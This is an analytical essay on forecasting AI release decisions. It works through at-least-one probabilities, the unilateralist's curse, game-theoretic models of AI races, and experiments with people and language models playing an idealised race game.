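The calculations so far produce single-actor forecasts, the probability that one named actor will do something. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability often needs an at-least-one forecast instead, the probability that at least one member of a group will do it. As in the earlier example of six developers, this is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of developers and p is each one's independent chance of releasing. If p = 0.2, the probability is 67% with five developers and 89% with ten.

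Suppose one of these developers announces that it will not release. The forecast for that developer falls from 20% to roughly zero, but the chance that at least one of the others releases is still 59% if four remain and 87% if nine remain. One refusal therefore changes the group forecast little, as long as that developer was no more likely to release than the others. If one developer had a 60% chance and four had 10% each, the average would still be 20%, and the chance of at least one release would be 74%. If the developer with the 60% chance then ruled out a release, the group's chance would fall to 34%.

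On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Mythos Preview public, as reported in Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. On 13 May, Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities, and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. The institute also reported that both models substantially exceeded its earlier trends in the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete. Someone who forecast that Anthropic would hold Mythos back would have been right, but if they had concluded that the public would therefore have no access to a model this good at finding security flaws, they would have been wrong within about five weeks.

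Forecasts that at least one developer will act matter most for published weights, because a single release makes the weights available and nobody can undo it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites AISI's cyber evaluations of July 2026, in which leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

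Even when withholding doesn't prevent a release elsewhere, it can delay access. In Commey's model, someone who wants a dangerous ability has several routes to it, such as theft, independent development or a competitor's release. Each route succeeds at a constant rate, and the rates add up. Suppose there are five routes, each with a rate of 0.2 a year. The total rate is then 1 a year, and the average wait is 12 months. If one developer's restraint closes one route, the total rate falls to 0.8 a year and the average wait rises to 15 months. The extra three months could help people fix security flaws, although the at-least-one forecast for a long period would barely change.

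### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful release can be likely even if every developer cares about the public good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why. In its model, any one of several agents can take an action alone, and each wants to take it only if it would do good. Each agent estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimate equals the true value, V*, plus a random error that is independent of the other agents' errors.

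An agent takes a harmful action only if it overestimates the action's value enough to make it look good. The probability of this is p = 1 − F(−V*), where V* is the action's true value and F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1. Then p is 16%, so a single agent usually makes the right decision. But the chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

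Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in their model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic agent determines the outcome. Among five agents, the largest error averages about 1.16, enough to make an action worth −1 look slightly beneficial. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but only one had to believe that a few rabbits would do little harm.

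A forecast of whether at least one developer will act therefore depends more on the views of the most optimistic developer than on those of the typical one. Competitive pressure makes the problem worse because a developer may also count its own profit as a reason to act. If profit adds 0.5 to the value each of the five agents sees in the action, each one's chance of acting rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one acts rises from 58% to 84%.

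The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block something. Suppose that a pause in AI development works only if all five leading developers join, and that each has an independent 80% chance of joining. The chance of a full pause is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though each developer is likely to join.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, objects that the model's agents naively follow their own estimates. A more careful agent would notice that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction would be evidence that they had judged the action harmful. In the post's example, there are 15 agents whose first impressions are right 75% of the time. If they all reason this way, an agent with a favourable impression acts only about 15% of the time. By the post's formula, this lowers the chance that somebody takes a harmful action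 from 99% to about 43%.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar solution but doubt that people can usually carry out the reasoning. The argument also assumes that agents care only whether someone acts, not who does, but an AI company that lets a rival release first may lose customers. I therefore expect careful reasoning to help much less among competitors than among scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous result.

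Institutions may do more to prevent unilateral action. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that most cities could probably afford to start cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the atmosphere, yet it is hard to imagine one doing so over the world's objections. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. Governments have since begun to intervene in AI releases. An American order can lower the chance of release for several developers at once, but it has little effect on the chance for a Chinese developer.

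Another forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted alone have often done much good. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that there are many such cases in history. These cases are a reason to hesitate before discouraging independent action, but they have no bearing on how likely someone is to act.

### When developers' decisions are linked

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n works only if the decisions are independent. If five developers each have a 20% chance of releasing but always make the same choice, the chance of at least one release is 20%, rather than the 67% the formula gives. If exactly one of the five will release, and each is equally likely to be that one, each developer still has a 20% chance but a release is certain. So if we know only that each developer has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one release could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

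A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose the industry is relaxed half the time, when each developer has a 35% chance of releasing, and cautious the other half, when each has a 5% chance. The average is still 20%, but the chance of at least one release falls from 67% to 56% with five developers, and from 89% to 69% with ten.

A single abstainer should also change the forecast more when developers respond to the same events. If one of the five developers holds back, the forecaster has some reason to think that the industry is cautious, and the chance of a release by at least one of the other four falls to 44%. If the developers decided independently, it would be 59%.

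AI developers share some influences. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledged that real agents' information is likely not independent. Developers follow the same research and may face the same regulators. In September 2026, Anthropic executives called for developers to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal in the same month that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Competition can also make developers' decisions diverge, because a developer that holds back leaves customers for its rivals to win.

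The way people judge risk also links developers' decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that the danger of publishing weights should be measured against what existing alternatives already make possible. By this standard, one publication makes the next similar one look less risky, which makes a second and third more likely. It can't affect the chance of the first publication, except through developers who expect it. Forecasting how many developers will publish therefore requires modeling the order of events, which the simple formula leaves out.

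### Telling an explanation from an excuse

The quasi-laws discussed earlier allow for explained exceptions, but a list written in advance can't include a kind of exception that nobody has thought of yet. When a new kind appears, the forecaster should ask whether the explanation for it includes a condition that predicts further exceptions.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra became public one day before its annual developers' conference. The company said the model had not met its standards for safety and alignment. This event fits both "developers withhold models just before conferences" and "developers withhold models that fail safety tests." To choose between them, we have to look at other conferences and other failed tests, including any failed tests that developers ignored.

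Mythos is a harder comparison. Anthropic said it was worried that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* says that sceptics will call such claims publicity stunts and that there may be some truth in this, but it warns against dismissing the danger and cites AISI's evaluation in support. If the danger explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos, we should expect Anthropic to restrict later models with the same abilities too, unless it has safeguards that block their misuse.

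That is roughly what happened with the next versions. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with some sensitive work blocked, was generally available. This supports the danger explanation, though a company might also repeat a successful publicity stunt. If a second restriction had an 80% chance under the danger explanation and a 40% chance under the publicity explanation, it favours the danger explanation by only 2 to 1.

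With enough cases, a forecaster could test explanations for a counterexample statistically. In *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, Kowalenko proposes replacing the vague phrase "other things being equal" with conditions taken from a regression model, which estimates how much each condition changes the outcome. A condition that happens to fit one exception would then get little support. Few cases of withheld AI models are known so far, so a regression could probably handle only one or two conditions. It makes sense to start with obvious ones, such as failed safety tests.

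An explanation that passes the test changes which forecasts the forecaster should revise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of release whether or not a model has failed a safety test, but has so little evidence about models that failed that the 90% for them is worth only one case. A developer then withholds a model that failed. The forecast for models that fail drops to 45%, while the forecast for models that pass stays at 90%. If one model in five fails, the overall chance of release is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 45%, or 81%. This is close to the 82% in the ten-case calculation, which used no explanation, but the forecaster can now give different probabilities for models that pass and models that fail.

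## What do models of competition predict, and under which conditions?

When past cases are scarce, a forecaster can also start from theory. Economists and philosophers have modeled AI races by specifying each developer's aims and options, then looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. The best-known prediction is a race to the bottom, but with fairly small changes to the assumptions, the models predict instead that rivals will stop together or that each will wait for the other to launch first.

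### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind whose AI works, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

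If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, from the added risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk.

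A higher μ means that talent and resources matter more, and that a team gains less ground by skipping precautions. At μ = 2, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous:

| Chance of disaster (e = 1, μ = 2) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
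| 5 teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and the enmity between teams, e. If the leader chooses safety s, the probability of avoiding disaster, a runner-up that accepts defeat has an expected payoff of s(1 − e), while one that cuts its own safety just enough to overtake expects about s − Δ. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster and a leader 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk.

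The leading AI developers look more like the second case, since within about five weeks GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at finding security flaws. But more information can also lower the risk. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes earlier work in which actors who learn that they are far behind give up, which lowers the risk, and actors who overestimate a rival put too much into capability. Even in the original model, two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 run a 78% risk if each knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are public.

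Adding teams usually increases the risk too. But when e is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model fits a single decisive race better than it fits ordinary product launches, because its only prize goes to whoever finishes first. A company that comes second with one AI product can try again a few months later. The model explains why a narrow lead might tempt a developer to cut tests, but its numerical results don't apply to the next release by OpenAI or Google.

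### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the teams with firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe but delays the AGI's arrival.

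If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. According to Dziuda, this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

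An invented example shows how this can happen. Five firms are racing to build AGI, and each is equally likely to win. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. The first AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 100. The firm that builds it therefore expects to lose 20 (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100). A firm that stays out expects to lose 60. A firm that races faces the same risk but also has a one-in-five chance of winning and a 40% chance that the win is safe, which is worth 8, so it expects to lose 52. Racing is the better choice unless the firm's withdrawal would cut the risk by more than 8 percentage points. If withdrawal cut the risk from 60% to 50%, the firm would expect to lose 50 by staying out, so it should leave.

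What executives say may not predict what their companies will do. A chief executive can sincerely believe that AGI is a bad bet, ask the government for rules that bind everyone, and still launch as fast as possible. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the competitive pressure on each of them. Calls for regulation are therefore weak evidence that a company will slow down alone.

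In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms are competing. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources can make development safer because firms can fund both speed and safety, while above it they raise the risk. Nobody has measured where the critical number lies for the AI industry, so a funding round could be a sign of either more caution or less.

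Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to slower, safer work, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) describes a related contest in which players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology, and tighter restrictions make it less useful against rivals. Whenever the players don't randomise, they all end up with the same restrictions, even if some care much more about safety than others. If AI companies behaved like this, a forecaster should expect the same restrictions from all of them, including the most safety-minded. Whether real rivals match one another's caution has to be checked against the record of 2026.

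### When would two rivals stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models why stopping is difficult.

Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. At every moment there is some chance, called the hazard, of a disaster that ends all profits for good. The hazard depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and disappears once both firms have stopped.

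A firm deciding whether to continue compares the percentage by which a little more progress would raise its future profits with the chance that it would cause a disaster and wipe them all out. If another month of work would raise profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster, the firm should continue, but it should stop if the gain has shrunk to 1% with the same risk.

This comparison gives an upper and a lower limit on how far the technology goes, provided that each firm sees at once when the other stops. The upper limit is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop even if it believed, too optimistically, that the rival would advance no further. Each firm knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced at all, which would make the firm in effect a monopolist.

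In one example, the firms compete for shares of a market that grows as the technology improves. When they are level, an advance raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 through market growth and 0.5 through market share, or 0.8 in all. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows with the technology level t as 0.2 × e^(0.4t), where e is here the mathematical constant. The ceiling is the level at which the hazard reaches 0.8, which is t = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5. The floor is about 1.9, because the gain in market share shrinks as a firm pulls away from a rival that isn't advancing. If the hazard starts at 0.4 instead, the firms stop sooner, with a ceiling of about 1.7 and a floor of about 0.9.

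*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the cost of a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even an enormous danger deters nobody. The two results differ largely because the models differ in what a firm can achieve by holding back. A firm has little reason to take the danger into account if its rival will go ahead regardless, but stopping can remove the danger if the rival will stop too. A forecaster who expects a frightening test result to slow the whole industry is therefore assuming that developers expect their rivals to follow if they hold back.

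A firm may take some time to find out that its rival has stopped. In a second example, a firm's own advances raise its profit at a rate of 0.5 per period, its rival's advances cut it at a rate of 0.25, the hazard is constant at 1, and the firm discounts future profits at a rate of 0.1. Since the hazard exceeds the rate at which a firm's own advances raise its profit, both firms should stop immediately. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 1/0.1, or 10, to each firm. Racing until the disaster is worth 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25), or 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25), or 0.74.

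Racing forever is then an equilibrium if firms take more than 15 periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped. This threshold is surprisingly long, given that the disaster arrives after one period on average. With a 15-period delay, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before the disaster, but survival is worth so much more than racing that this chance is enough to make stopping worthwhile. With shorter delays, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, though they may first wait for each other to do so.

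Distrust does more damage. Suppose the average delay is two periods and each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If a firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, a firm would gain by stopping first if its rival were too likely to hold out, which limits how often two willing firms can fail to stop. At 80%, they fail at most 0.3% of the time. But each firm then has a 20% chance of being the type that never stops, so there is a 36% chance that at least one is, and disaster is then certain.

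Better monitoring shortens the delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, but a new inspection scheme could make a pause less likely before it made one more likely. If each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop, the two can still stop together when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 periods. With delays between 0.6 and 2.3 periods they can't, because a firm loses so little by waiting to check that its rival has really stopped that it is tempted to wait. With delays below 0.6 periods, a firm does better by stopping first, because its rival will learn of the stop so quickly.

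### Launching first or letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) contains the model closest to an ordinary release decision. Two firms each have an AI model that may be unsafe, and each can launch now, launch in a second period or not launch at all. A firm that waits can run more tests. Launching a model reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. The total market profit is 1 per period. A firm earns its market share of that profit if its model is safe, and pays the same share of a liability L if it is unsafe.

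The reason to hurry is first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from releasing before rivals. In the model, a firm that launches a safe product alone keeps a share k of the market, more than half, after its rival arrives. Suppose that k is 80%, L is 1, further tests would catch every unsafe model, and the two models are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The firms' total payoffs over the two periods are then:

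| Chance that the models are unsafe | Both launch early | One launches early | Both wait | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.175 each | 0.26 for the early firm, 0.09 for the late one | 0.225 each | Both launch early |
| 60% | 0.10 each | 0.12 for the early firm, 0.08 for the late one | 0.20 each | Both launch early, or both wait |
| 65% | 0.025 each | −0.02 for the early firm, 0.07 for the late one | 0.175 each | Both wait |

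Here is the calculation for the 60% row. If both firms wait, the tests screen out unsafe models at no cost, and the firms share a profit of 1 with probability 40%, so each expects 0.20. If one launches early, it expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 in the first period and 80% of 0.4, or 0.32, in the second, for a total of 0.12. Its rival expects the other 20% of 0.4, which is 0.08.

At 55%, each firm does better by launching early whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. This race to the bottom is a prisoner's dilemma. At 65%, the expected liability outweighs the extra market share, so neither firm launches early.

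Less accurate tests can produce the opposite problem. If the risk is still 65% but testing catches only 70% of unsafe models, waiting together is worth only about 0.01 to each firm, since some unsafe models will pass the tests. If one firm launched early, both would learn whether the technology was safe, and their combined payoff would rise from about 0.02 to 0.05. But the early firm would lose 0.02 while its rival gained 0.07. Each firm would therefore rather the other launched first, and neither launches early, which Choi and his co-authors call insufficient entry.

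This explains the order in which the predictions change as risk rises. With L = 1, both periods counting equally and k at 80%, a race to the bottom can occur when the chance that a model is unsafe is between 50% and about 62%. Between about 62% and 73%, the gain from letting a rival try first can exceed the gain in market share, so that too few firms launch early. Above about 73%, early launches aren't worthwhile even for firms that coordinate. Whether either problem occurs within its range also depends on how good the tests are and how similar the models are.

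"Too few" here means fewer than would maximize the firms' combined profits. If an unsafe model would do great harm to everyone else and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither firm launches early. A forecaster can therefore use the free-riding argument to predict delay without assuming that delay is bad for society.

### When the same payoffs allow two outcomes

In the 60% row of the table, each firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival launches early, the firm's payoff is 0.10 from launching early and 0.08 from waiting. If the rival waits, its payoff is 0.12 from launching early and 0.20 from waiting. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both firms launch early and one where both wait. Choi and colleagues call the first, which is worse for both firms, a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

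*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". In the 60% row, a firm that launches early gains 0.02 if its rival also launches and loses 0.08 if the rival waits, so the argument holds only for a firm that puts the chance of a rival launch above 80%. A leaked launch date could raise the firm's estimate above that threshold even if the technology, the tests and the market stayed the same.

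Knowing every number in the table isn't enough to predict what the firms will do, because the model doesn't give a probability for each equilibrium. Choi and his co-authors often assume that firms settle on the outcome that is better for both, mainly to keep the exposition short, and they note that including the other outcome makes the race to the bottom considerably more common. That assumption is a strong one for forecasting, because it supposes that competing firms have already found a way to trust each other.

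Sometimes a model predicts how many firms will launch early but not which. If the chance that the models are unsafe is 62.5% and the tests catch 70% of unsafe models, a firm earns more by launching when its rival waits (0.05 instead of 0.03) and more by waiting when its rival launches (0.075 instead of 0.0625). If neither firm randomises, exactly one launches early. With nothing to distinguish the firms, the probability of an early launch is 50% for each firm and 100% for at least one of them. In the 60% row, where the firms copy each other, a forecaster with no idea which outcome to expect would put both probabilities at 50%.

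The two cases also differ in how a firm responds when it learns that its rival has postponed a launch. In the 60% row, the firm becomes more likely to wait, but with the weaker tests it becomes more likely to launch. A forecaster who expects one developer to slow down because its rival did therefore needs a reason to think that the developers are in the first situation.

### Conditions that reverse the prediction

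The durability of a lead is probably the most useful condition to check. In the 55% row, both firms launch early because the first mover keeps 80% of the market. If the first mover kept only 60% and the danger stayed the same, both firms would wait, because waiting has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Waiting yields 0.18 rather than 0.175 if the rival launches, and 0.225 rather than 0.17 if the rival waits.

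Choi and colleagues give good reasons to expect an advantage from launching AI models early: user data improves the next model, a strong model helps researchers build its successor, and customers find it harder to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. They also cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weak where rivals can get the same data or where extra data soon stops helping. Vercel's usage figures are mixed evidence. The rapid rise of open models suggests that a lead in traffic can vanish quickly, but Anthropic kept most of the spending. Forecasters should look at the share of revenue a developer keeps after a rival has caught up, because market share on launch day is a poor guide to how long a lead lasts.

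Whether the firms race also depends on how similar their models are. If the two firms' risks were independent, a race would no longer be certain in the 55% row, which would have two equilibria like the 60% row. A firm that launched first would be less likely to face a safe competitor later, and would have less to gain from getting ahead of one. Similar models make racing more likely when tests are accurate, but give each firm more reason to let the other go first when tests are poor. A forecaster who sees the same flaw in several companies' models therefore has to know how much the companies trust their own tests before judging whether the flaw makes a race more likely.

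Rules can shift competition from one decision to another. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) analyses firms whose AI models improve with development time but which gain by releasing first. These firms release earlier than would be best for society. A compulsory waiting period can make matters worse, because firms then compete to announce early, and the model's quality is fixed before the wait begins. Under such a law, firms could still be racing even though launches came late, so a forecaster would have to study announcements. In the same analysis, voluntary safety commitments can hold if rivals can observe them and have reason to believe them.

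### Where the assumptions fit badly

Two of the four models have only two firms, and the AI industry has more. Fudenberg and Koh note that their ceiling also applies to larger groups as long as everyone sees immediately who has stopped. Distrust is much harder to overcome in larger groups, because a pause that needs every developer to join becomes less likely with each additional developer. In the model, one firm that never stops makes the disaster certain, so the results for two firms are probably too optimistic.

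Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is irreversible and leave the possibility of restarting to future work. That assumption fits poorly with what developers did in 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while promising other models soon. A company that holds back one model keeps its staff and computers and can return to the race within weeks. It gives up less than a company that stops irreversibly, which should make holding back more common, but rivals also learn less from it about what the company will do next.

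The models also differ on when the danger arises. In *Racing to Ruin* it comes from developing the technology, and in *AI Safety and Competition* it comes from launching it. A developer that withholds an AI system but uses it for its own research avoids the danger of launching but not the danger of developing. Neither model covers a company that launches less and develops more, although that is a plausible response to an AI system that is both useful and risky.

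The most serious problem for forecasting is that the firms in these models know the odds of disaster. In the model by Choi and his co-authors, firms revise their estimates after tests, but both start from the same correct probability. Real developers have to guess the probability. For example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, but that statement does not specify how likely they are. An optimistic company may therefore consider a risk acceptable when a pessimistic one would wait.

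Small errors matter because a slight change in the risk can change the prediction. The risks in the table are high only because the liability is no larger than one period's profit. If an accident would cost 99 times that profit, with the rest of the example unchanged, there would be a race to the bottom when the chance that the models are unsafe is between 1% and 1.3%. Between 1.3% and 1.6% there would be two equilibria, and above 1.6% both firms would wait. To apply the model to a single launch, a forecaster would have to know whether the developer puts the risk at 1.2%, 1.5% or 1.7%.

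## Does competition make people and firms cut corners in experiments and other industries?

The models of competition assume that firms know the payoffs and reason well. To find out how people actually respond, researchers have paid volunteers to play rival AI companies and have studied industries with good records of both competition and quality. In most of these studies, people and firms take more risks or do worse work when a rival threatens to overtake them. But many of the effects are small, some disappear under a different analysis, and they are far more useful for predicting averages than for predicting one firm's next decision.

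### An AI race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them and had each play a company racing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 players. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

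Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

These rules gave players a strong reason to match each other. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the average, and the maximum risk is 60%. If both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one chooses Unsafe once and the other always chooses Safe, the first finishes half a step ahead and has expected earnings of 103 points, while the second has 8.6. The second player could tie the race by choosing Unsafe once in reply, which would raise their expected earnings to 56.

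Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered their main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players with a greater general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and those who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it.

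Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that people do respond when the danger is very low. But the group played later than the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 34% of the other players. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant.

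### How much does falling behind matter?

After finding no support for their main hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices players made after the first round. Exploratory searches like this are more likely to turn up coincidences, so the results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest regression, a player who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times higher odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival's last move had been Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. The researchers also ran the type of regression they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. In that regression, the odds were only about 1.3 times higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p =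 0.057, where the threshold is 0.05). The size of the effect therefore depends on the method, though the smaller figure may be too low because a pair can become reckless by copying each other.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the fullest regression, the effect of being behind depends on what both players have just done:

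| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Odds of choosing Unsafe, for each step further behind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 34% higher |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Unsafe | Safe | 16% lower |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 19% lower |

Falling behind made players more willing to take risks only if they had just played Safe. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so more than half of the decisions fall in the bottom two rows, where the estimated effect of falling behind is to make players less willing to take risks. Even the 34% in the top row is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's opening move (p = 0.11). Simpler regressions, which estimate one effect of race position for all situations, suggest that players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

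Falling behind may well tempt careful players to make unsafe moves, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The numbers could hide a real effect. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were reckless from the start, and this makes falling behind appear to encourage unsafe moves less than it does. Fernández Domingos and Han also review earlier tournament experiments, in which people often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize.

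The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people act less safely, because every player had one rival and the same prize. To measure the effect of competition, the researchers would have needed a group playing for the same money with no rival, or with several. The game also differed from a real AI race in that an Unsafe player risked only their own earnings, whereas a dangerous model can harm people who had no say in its release.

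*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, has the most useful result for a forecaster. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each person's next move from both players' last moves, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. The rival's last move was by far the most informative of these, but the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for Safe and for Unsafe moves) was only 54%, when guessing would give 50%. A forecaster of real AI launches knows much less about the rules and payoffs than these researchers did.

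### Language models in place of people

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants, and a forecaster could do the same by asking a model to play the head of an AI company. Pham and colleagues tested this approach by putting seven language models into the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

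Each model's races also varied much less than the human players' races. Pham and colleagues grouped the races by how the first five rounds went and found eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

One model, GPT-5.4-nano, came close to the human average, with 54% Unsafe moves, but it reacted differently to its rival. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the information that helped predict people's choices, but only 7% for the model's. Someone who compared only the averages would have wrongly thought the model a good substitute for people.

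An AI model that plays the game more skillfully doesn't necessarily behave more like people. Pham and colleagues rebuilt an evolutionary model of the race, in which successful strategies spread, and it predicts that players should respond sharply to the danger. At its main setting, it predicts 98% Unsafe moves when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People's share of Unsafe moves stayed at 56%. Claude Opus 5 did respond sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. An AI model that reasons well about payoffs could therefore be a poor guide to how executives who reason less well will act.

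Weaker models may not follow the game at all. Pham and colleagues quizzed Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed with the story around the game. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories with identical rules.

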